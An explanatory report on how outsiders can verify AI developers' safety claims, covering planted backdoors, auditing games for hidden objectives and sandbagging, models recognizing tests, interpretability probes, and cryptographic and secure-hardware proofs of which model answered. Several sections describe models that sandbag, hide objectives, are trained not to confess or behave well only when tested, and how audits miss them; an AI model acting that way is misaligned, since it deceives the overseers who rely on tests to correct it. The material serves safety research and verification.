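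Anthropic's agreement with much of the verdict doesn't help either. People tend to believe a company when it admits something against its interests, but this admission may also have served Anthropic's interests. Rapid acceleration worries regulators, but investors may well like a company that improves its product twice as fast as before, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

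Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the client's ledgers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity before METR's report came out, argues that the AI field isn't ready for the public to rely on evaluators in the same way. Accountants apply settled rules to standardized statements, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks standards can't develop while everyone relies on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

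Her argument is strongest for questions of method, such as whether AECI is a good measure of progress, where many researchers might spot a flaw that a small team had missed. It is weaker for facts that an expert can look up, such as how much computing power Anthropic used, because a trusted person's word may be enough for those.

Showing the evidence to more people in confidence is an option between publishing it in full and publishing only a verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose this for boards and some regulators. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members of Congress should want to read METR's full report. A second team of evaluators could read the 100 pages and publish its own verdict. If it agreed with METR, the public still wouldn't have the evidence but would know that the conclusion didn't depend on one group's judgment.

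## Why claims about a model's internals are hard to verify

If a developer gave an outside inspector the complete weights of its model, the inspector could run the model on any input, record its activations and retrain copies to see how they change. She would still struggle to confirm four important claims, because the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them everything a model might do.

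| The developer's claim | What the inspector might prove | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden objective | That it has one, by finding a pattern of behavior that others can reproduce | That it has none |
| It contains no planted trigger | That a particular input sets off unwanted behavior | That no such input exists |
| The developer didn't train it on certain data | That it did, if the model reproduces long, distinctive passages | That it didn't, or that its list of data is complete |
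| The model didn't hold back in tests | That it can do more than it showed, by getting a better performance out of it | That it has no further ability to bring out |

As with tests of ability, one good counterexample can disprove any of these claims, but how much a search that finds none supports a claim depends on how thorough the search was.

### Planted triggers and the 2022 theorem

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a secret condition that makes a model behave differently. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval when the application is changed slightly. Testing the model on past applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the right change hardly ever occurs by chance.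 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could find it some other way.

The first result is about a bank with query access, which can submit applications and read the decisions but can't see inside the model. It holds for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. No efficient method (one whose running time stays manageable as models grow) can find even one application on which the doctored model and the honest original disagree, so running more tests won't help the bank. A bank that could read the weights might notice the added machinery, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

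In the second result, no efficient method can tell the doctored model from an honest one, even if the bank has the weights, the design and the training data. It holds only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random numbers. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network, which is called the "planted clique" problem.

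For these two kinds of network, the theorem rules out a scanner that can reliably certify from any model's weights that the model has no backdoor. Building one would mean solving a problem that cryptographers or computer scientists believe can't feasibly be solved. A clean scan would be almost equally likely with or without a backdoor, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1. The theorem also undermines certificates of robustness, which are meant to guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Even if a training method guaranteed robustness, a dishonest developer could supply a model that looked as if it came from that method but had a backdoor on every input.

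The theorem shows much less about ordinary language models, whose many layers all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They don't show that any existing model has a backdoor, or that all backdoors are undetectable. The backdoor in the second result also has a weakness. Anyone who obtained one altered application and its original could alter others in the same way, so an investigator might learn a lot from a single incident.

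They also suggest ways to prevent or disable a backdoor without finding it. The developer could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Or the bank could run the model on several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the answers, which would cancel the effect of small changes. This fails if the developer knows how much noise to expect and designs the backdoor to withstand it, and too much noise makes the model useless.

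Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about a saboteur who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labeled examples as the saboteur used, can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. This is possible because the saboteur relied on the training procedure to learn the rule from examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn, the saboteur can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor whose rule the defender couldn't reconstruct.

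The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, though, and an inspector of a model that seems clean has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, and a developer can do both. It should therefore be more reassuring to a developer worried about sabotage by outsiders than to a regulator worried about the developer.

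### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by giving them a model with a hidden property that the researchers already know about. In an auditing game, a red team trains the property into a model, and blue teams try to discover it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores answers as a person might. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing them. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five without further training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.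 The red team also trained the model not to admit that it had this objective.

| Team | Access | Found the hidden objective? | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into simpler features, some of which people can interpret. Team 1 used one to find the telltale documents, but Marks and colleagues later showed that the team could have found them with a simple search of the training data by meaning. Team 3 had access to the weights but never used it. The team questioned the model in unusual ways until certain phrases kept coming up, and was about to search the data for those phrases when it found the documents through another clue.

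The training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the weights. The game can't confirm this, because no team had the weights without the data, and Team 4 also differed from the others in that its members came from outside Anthropic. Finding the objective may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, since a small set of documents stated the information behind it. The game also doesn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none, because the only model in it had one.

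### Checking what a developer trained a model on

The three successful teams also depended on the red team's honesty. Only about one document in 10,000 in the main training dataset mentioned the invented errors. If the red team had quietly removed those documents before sharing the data, the teams' job would have been much harder. A real auditor therefore needs to know that the developer's account of its training data is complete.

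*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies disclosures about data by how much they reveal. At the first level, a developer describes the data, such as where it came from and whether it includes personal information, or how it obtained the data and whom it paid. At the second level, the developer gives access to the data itself, for example by answering yes-or-no questions about particular documents, sharing a sample, or handing over everything.

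Claims about training data are very hard to check from the finished model. A model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, so an inspector who fails to extract a passage hasn't shown that the developer left it out. Even if she extracts one, she may not know which source it came from, because copies of books and news articles appear all over the web. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labeled it earned. Shen and colleagues suggest that challenges to such claims may have to come from consumers, workers or data suppliers who know the claims are wrong.

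When a developer shares the data it says it used to train a model, an inspector needs to check whether it used that data and whether it used anything else. She can check the first by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the shared text with those it assigns to text it wasn't trained on, since models usually assign higher probabilities to their training text. The second is much harder to check because she needs to know what to look for. A novelist can test for her own novel, but a regulator who suspects that a company trained its model on unpublished research into pathogens may have no copy to test with.

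The same problem affects claims about how a developer trained a model, such as Anthropic's claim that it doesn't train on the model's chain of thought. Training produces the weights, but they don't contain a record of how it was done.

### Searching for deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game on sandbagging, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. The red team supplied five models. Three were honest, and two underperformed unless a hidden signal was present. To mislead the investigators, the red team gave some of the models harmless odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, had the models' weights and, for comparison, a weaker model they knew to be honest.

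In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability after phase one | After phase two |
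|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had accused all three honest models and declared Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". After the second phase, it had classified two correctly. A regulator who relied on these verdicts would have done worse than by guessing, although five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

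Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question made it perform at its full ability on that test. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try the method on the kind of task where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggested that the method could have caught Oak and probably cleared Yew. Some false alarms would have remained, because training also improved the scores of some honest models.

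A regulator who wants to know what a model can do may not need to decide whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. She can have someone train a copy on a few correct answers, test it again, and use the higher of the two scores. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers for now, but warn that full performance may have been easier to restore in their models than in one that held back because of objectives it had developed itself. The method also requires correct answers to train on, which are harder to supply for open-ended tasks than for a quiz.

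### From planted secrets to natural ones

In the largest test of auditing methods so far, an auditor's success at finding a hidden behavior depended heavily on how it was trained into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied prompts.

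Tools that read or altered a model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One, which adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misunderstood.

The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behavior, and most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers had also trained these models not to confess, using the stronger of their two methods.

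A hidden objective that emerged during a developer's normal training would have neither of these histories, so nobody knows which success rate would apply to it. That rate determines how much an audit that finds nothing should lower a regulator's suspicion. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor who never reports one that isn't there finds none. If the auditor would catch 75% of such objectives, matching the success of three teams out of four in the 2025 game, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 3%. It should fall only to about 7% if the auditor would catch 35.5%, and to about 9% if the auditor would catch 10%.

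Natural objectives could also be easier to find than planted ones. The red teams trained their models to keep secrets, which developers presumably don't do on purpose. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might plan it in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. The models in the games were trained in a way that made such planning unnecessary, so the games give no reason to expect a higher or lower success rate on real models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the difficulty of knowing whether an audit caught everything as one of two major challenges for audits like Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.

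### When a model can recognize a test

An inspector who can't read a model's objectives from its weights has to infer them mainly from its behavior. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares this to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him, when they knew he was judging them.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before releasing it. The company thinks the assistant is 50% likely to be misaligned, meaning it would write insecure code on purpose. Suppose a misaligned assistant does this in 1% of tasks. If the assistant produces no insecure code in 1,000 tests, a simple calculation puts the chance that it is misaligned at less than 1 in 20,000.

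This calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant is as likely to misbehave in a test as in real use. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time.

| Share of tests the assistant recognizes | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Correct probability of misalignment after a clean result |
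|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Tests remain very informative if the assistant recognizes half of them, but the company learns almost nothing if the assistant recognizes 99%. Running more tests helps unless the assistant recognizes all of them, in which case the company learns nothing.

A model can behave differently during tests without having conscious intentions. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and used test periods to remove those that replicated quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during the tests. A developer that penalizes bad behavior only in tests the model can recognize could accidentally produce a model that behaves well only in those tests.

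### How often models recognize tests

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

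These scores depend partly on the method. A question that worked well with one model could leave another scoring close to chance, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. The answers also depended on which AI model had produced the real-use records. The scores measure only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or would behave differently as a result.

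Researchers also look for spontaneous mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, but these can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive Anthropic models.

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterward | Mentioned being tested without prompting |
|---|---|---|
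| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The rate in the last column can fall because a model recognizes fewer tests, or because it recognizes them without mentioning it. Someone who saw only that column would have thought that the newer model was less aware of tests.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's rates of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested) were significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The paper proposes that auditors narrow the developer's claim instead of giving the model a score.

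OpenAI states in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could have passed many of those tests without being well aligned. OpenAI's strongest reply may be a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from real work than invented scenarios are, but the count depends on how accurately the monitor flags misbehavior.

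More realistic tests can't completely prevent models from recognizing that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers testers worry about arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI. The situation itself is therefore evidence to a model that it is being tested, however realistic the details are.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and ran its audits again. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that some kinds of misbehavior, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, rose modestly, with limited effects elsewhere. The obvious explanation is that the original tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test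 may be one of the ways the model recognizes misuse, in which case the same suspicion would help it recognize misuse by real users.

### Interpretability as evidence

Anthropic had to find those patterns before it could alter them. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, could in principle reveal a suspicion or an objective that never appears in the model's words. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score for an idea such as "this is a test". Researchers fit the formula to examples where they already know the answer.

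An inspector can check whether a probe measures what its makers think it does by trying it on new cases with known answers, including innocent ones that look suspicious. She can also change the internal pattern the probe detects and see whether the model's behavior changes as expected. The second check is stronger because a probe that passes the first might still be detecting something that only accompanies its intended target, such as the stilted wording of test questions.

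Donnelly and colleagues checked whether existing tools can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. To do this, they needed to know which prompts the model had recognized as tests. Asking the model might raise the suspicion, and a prompt's source shows only whether it was a test, not whether the model recognized it. They therefore trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of interpretability methods, including ten linear probes, to the model's activations from before the symbol appeared. None could reliably predict the symbol.

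The symbol was an imperfect answer key. When the researchers told the model that it was being tested, the symbol's frequency on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%, as it should have. But it stayed below 1% on a test of misbehavior in long tasks, so some of the methods' apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Similar tools might also work better on models other than the one studied. But the researchers deliberately made the task fairly easy, so a developer that claims to detect unstated suspicion in its own model should have to show that its method works.

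*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal readings suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. When individual conversation turns were counted, the readings indicated silent suspicion in 6.5% of turns. The model mentioned its suspicion in another 1.1% of turns, but the readings clearly agreed in only 0.3% of turns. If these figures are right, the readings missed or were unsure about nearly three-quarters of the cases where suspicion was visible in the text. They may do better on silent suspicion, but nobody has confirmed cases to check them against.

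A correct reading is also little use if investigators can't tell it is correct. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception pointed to one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms about honest models that behaved oddly. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though doing so would have somewhat improved its verdicts.

A member of the public who reads about such an analysis in a system card is in a weaker position than the blue team was, because she can't repeat it without the weights, the probe and the examples behind it. She has to trust the developer's report, and her doubts about the developer limit how much she can learn from a clean result, as doubts about a certifier's leniency would. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would have reported a clean reading whatever it found, the report's likelihood ratio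 can't exceed 5, even if the probe is perfect.

An outside evaluator with access to the weights could repeat the analysis, though the public would then have to trust the evaluator. Better still, the evaluator could secretly plant properties in some copies of the model but not others, then see which copies the developer's method flagged. Publishing the rates of misses and false alarms would reveal few trade secrets, and readers need those rates to interpret a report that the method found nothing.

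### The case for optimism

Researchers outside the large companies can now test many of these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 AuditBench models, and the UK AI Security Institute's team released its sandbagging models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a public version of the model from the first game. Skeptics can use these models to check whether the kind of analysis Anthropic applies to Claude's internals works when the hidden behavior is already known, although they still can't check Anthropic's analysis of Claude itself.

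Auditors also have several ways to catch a dishonest model. It would have to avoid raising suspicion in its answers, written reasoning and activations, and behave well in every test it failed to recognize. Anthropic judged that the 29% rate for Mythos Preview was low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's unusual behavior. That judgment is reasonable if the methods tend to fail on different cases. But if the same training that makes a model behave well in tests also makes its activations look harmless, several clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

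Inspectors can also make progress without solving the whole problem. Three teams found a hidden objective within days because they had the training data as well as the model. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. These results are promising for a regulator who can require a developer to open its data and let outsiders train copies of its model. A customer who can only send prompts has roughly the access of Team 4, which did not find the objective in more than 70 hours of searching.

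## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about models and tests

A customer who can only send prompts can use cryptography to check whether the model replying to her is the one an evaluator tested, though she can't search it for hidden objectives. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights for this check, and the evaluator doesn't have to publish the test questions.

### A proof of a test score

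Suppose a developer claims that version 4.1 of its model answered 92% of 3,000 multiple-choice questions about safety correctly. It won't release the weights, and the laboratory that wrote the questions won't publish them, because other developers could train on them. The two could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. This is a short string, calculated from the weights and some random numbers, that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer can't find different weights that match it.
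2. The laboratory publishes a commitment to the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule. Only then does it show the developer the questions, so the developer can't change the model to suit them.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions.
4. The developer publishes the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that some set of weights matches the first commitment and scores 92% on the test behind the second.
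5. Anyone can check the proof against the two commitments on an ordinary computer.

The developer sees the questions in step 2, so the laboratory needs new questions for the next version. If neither side may see the other's secret, they have to use secure hardware or compute on encrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that encrypted computation adds significant overhead.

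To prove a test result, the developer must also specify the test completely. Reuel and colleagues found that most published results lack a setting needed to repeat the test, but nobody can prove a calculation with a setting missing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose statements fix the prompt, the reply, the temperature, the maximum length and the rule for when to stop. The customer supplies a number that determines the model's random choices, which makes it harder for the developer to rerun a prompt until it gets an answer it likes. The developer could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces such an answer, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

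A proof can easily cover the scoring of multiple-choice answers. But if biologists have to decide whether an answer is dangerous, the proof can cover only the model's answers, and the reader has to trust the biologists' grades.

### How a short proof can check a long calculation

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids A and B of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications. If someone claims that the product is C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

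A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 300 million multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because whoever made the false claim didn't know r in advance.

A customer can't run this test herself when A contains secret weights. Proof systems such as Sable use a related method called sumcheck, in which the developer makes a series of claims about the calculation and answers a random challenge after each. A claim about a sum of billions of terms shrinks to a claim about one value at a random point, which the developer then has to show is consistent with its commitment. If the original sum is false, the chance that the cheat survives is at most

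n × d / |F|

where n is the number of rounds, d measures how complicated the formula is, and |F| is how many values each challenge could take. For a sum of a trillion terms, n is 40. With d = 3 and the roughly 2¹²⁴ possible challenges in Sable, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁵.

The developer calculates the challenges from a hash of everything it has claimed so far, so it can't choose convenient ones and no customer has to be online to send them. Anyone can check the finished proof later. Solberg puts the error for the whole system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

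Such a proof can still leak the weights if its designer doesn't hide them. Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a reader could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs. He therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the weights.

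### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion parameters

Proving times have fallen quickly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a system called ZKML needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. Another system, zkLLM, proved a run of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of one). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026)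 reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

| System | Model | Tokens proved together | Proving time on one GPU | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
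| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | 0.024 seconds |

These figures, which Solberg collected, were measured on different GPUs, and the systems prove different things. The first two hide the weights, while Sable doesn't. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed.

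A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Making the proofs is the most demanding step, taking 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Solberg estimates that Sable takes about 90 times as long as ordinary software and that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

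A company is unlikely to spend this much on every reply, but it could easily do so for a test. If each of the 3,000 multiple-choice questions filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, one GPU could generate proofs for the whole test in about eight hours. A checker would have to download 56 GB of proofs and spend about 14 hours verifying them.

The tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities are much longer. An AI agent that works on a software task for hours can read and write far more than FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, or the 16,384 that Solberg managed. He ran out of GPU memory when he tried about 32,000.

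FlashProve's software needs checking too. The FlashProve paper proves the protocol's security properties in Lean, the language OpenAI used for its mathematical proofs, but warns that the paper, the Lean version and the program might not match exactly. The fast C++ checker has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof. According to Infobae, the proofs don't hide the model's architecture, and someone who timed a proof might learn something about the weights. Anthropic calls the code an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong, and hasn't announced any plan to use it with Claude.

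### An integer copy of the model

Most of these systems prove a calculation slightly different from the one companies normally run. Ordinary AI software rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A server may change the order depending on how many customers it is serving, and a tiny difference in the result can change the next word the model writes and then everything after it.

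The proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with exact rules for rounding. But an honest company that serves the ordinary version can't always prove its own replies. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinarily generated replies with the integer model's first choices, and none matched throughout. That is unsurprising, because Solberg notes that on one set of texts the integer model chose a different token from the ordinary version at 6.8% of positions. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 tries.

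FlashProve can apply a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the model's first choice, but a cheaper model that produces similar text might then also pass the check.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself. The integer version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the usual version. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0% compared with 88.6%. Some customers would accept that loss. But the two versions chose different tokens at 13.7% of positions in ordinary text, so an evaluator should run the safety tests on the integer version too.

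Song, an independent researcher, proposes a method that leaves the company's software unchanged. The server records its calculation, commits to the record, and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding. But at the default setting, a provider could cheat by skipping just under half of the computation in every reply and always pass.

The number of pieces to check depends on how often a provider might retry. Song wants the chance of ever accepting a worse violation to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. If at least half of the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so k has to be at least 104. Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups. To catch a provider that skips a tenth of the work, each group needs 691 checks, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has proved a full reply at this strength only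 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using about an hour of GPU time, so it is too early to say whether the method will work for the largest models.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. A reader checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of a program she trusts. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research group FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support this.

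An enclave could let the developer and the laboratory keep their secrets from each other. Each first checks the attestation to confirm that the program inside will reveal only the score. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and the laboratory sends in its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Someone still has to read the program, because the hardware would sign a faulty one too.

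Confidential computing adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on Nvidia's H100, in which it reduced throughput by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. This makes long agent tasks practical, and the model can use its ordinary arithmetic.

In return, the reader has to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its defenses against side channels, such as clues from timing or power use. They also have to trust whoever physically controls the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". A bank that fears remote hackers may accept that exclusion, but it is more serious for a regulator who doubts a developer, because the developer may own the building where the chips are. If the developer's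 engineers extracted a signing key, they might be able to forge attestations for any model. The regulator could reduce this risk by having the test run in a data center that the developer doesn't control.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this hardware as a way to secure model weights and users' data. According to noze, a security chip in the June 2025 design measures each stage of startup, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic described the work as an early sketch.

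### Is the deployed model the tested one?

Meta's Llama 4 earned its high leaderboard score with a version that the public couldn't use. An evaluator could prevent this kind of confusion by publishing the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers would then ask for proofs or attestations that match it. The fingerprint has to cover the model's weights and the filters and hidden instructions around it, since changing any of these can make the product less safe.

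Customers don't need a proof of every reply. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a share s of requests, and a customer keeps her replies and later demands proofs for k of them, chosen at random. If every substituted reply would fail, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s at 5%, 60 proofs give her about a 95% chance. The provider can't repair a bad reply afterward, because it has to prove that the tested model wrote the exact text she already has. At FlashProve's lower overhead of about 72 times, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to the GPU time for processing prompts, and proving one in 100 would add 72%.

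A customer can use a statistical test called model equality testing without the provider's help. It compares replies from the interface with the genuine model's replies to the same prompts, to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance. According to Song, the test fails when a provider substitutes another model for 20% of requests or fewer, because the genuine replies dilute the difference. If a fifth of the replies come from another model, the overall difference is a fifth as large as if all of them did, and a test typically needs about 25 times as many samples to find it. At 5%, it needs about 400 times as many.

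Someone also has to supply the reference replies. If the model is secret, an evaluator could provide replies saved during the original test. But a provider that recognizes the test prompts can send those to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. A harmless software update could also change the replies enough to cause a false alarm.

Checks that use a model's internal values are more sensitive. Song describes three:

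- **TOPLOC** stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a request of 1,024 tokens. A checker runs the genuine model once on the same text and compares the values, allowing for rounding.
- **DiFR** detects models that a provider has compressed to four-bit numbers. Given one compressed and one genuine model, it would pick out the compressed one more than 999 times in 1,000.
- **SVIP** misses fewer than 5% of substitutions and wrongly accuses fewer than 3% of honest providers.

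When cheating is rare, a 3% false alarm rate can make most accusations wrong. If 1% of providers substitute models and SVIP's error rates are at those limits, only about 24% of the providers it accuses are guilty. An accusation should lead to a second check before anyone imposes a penalty.

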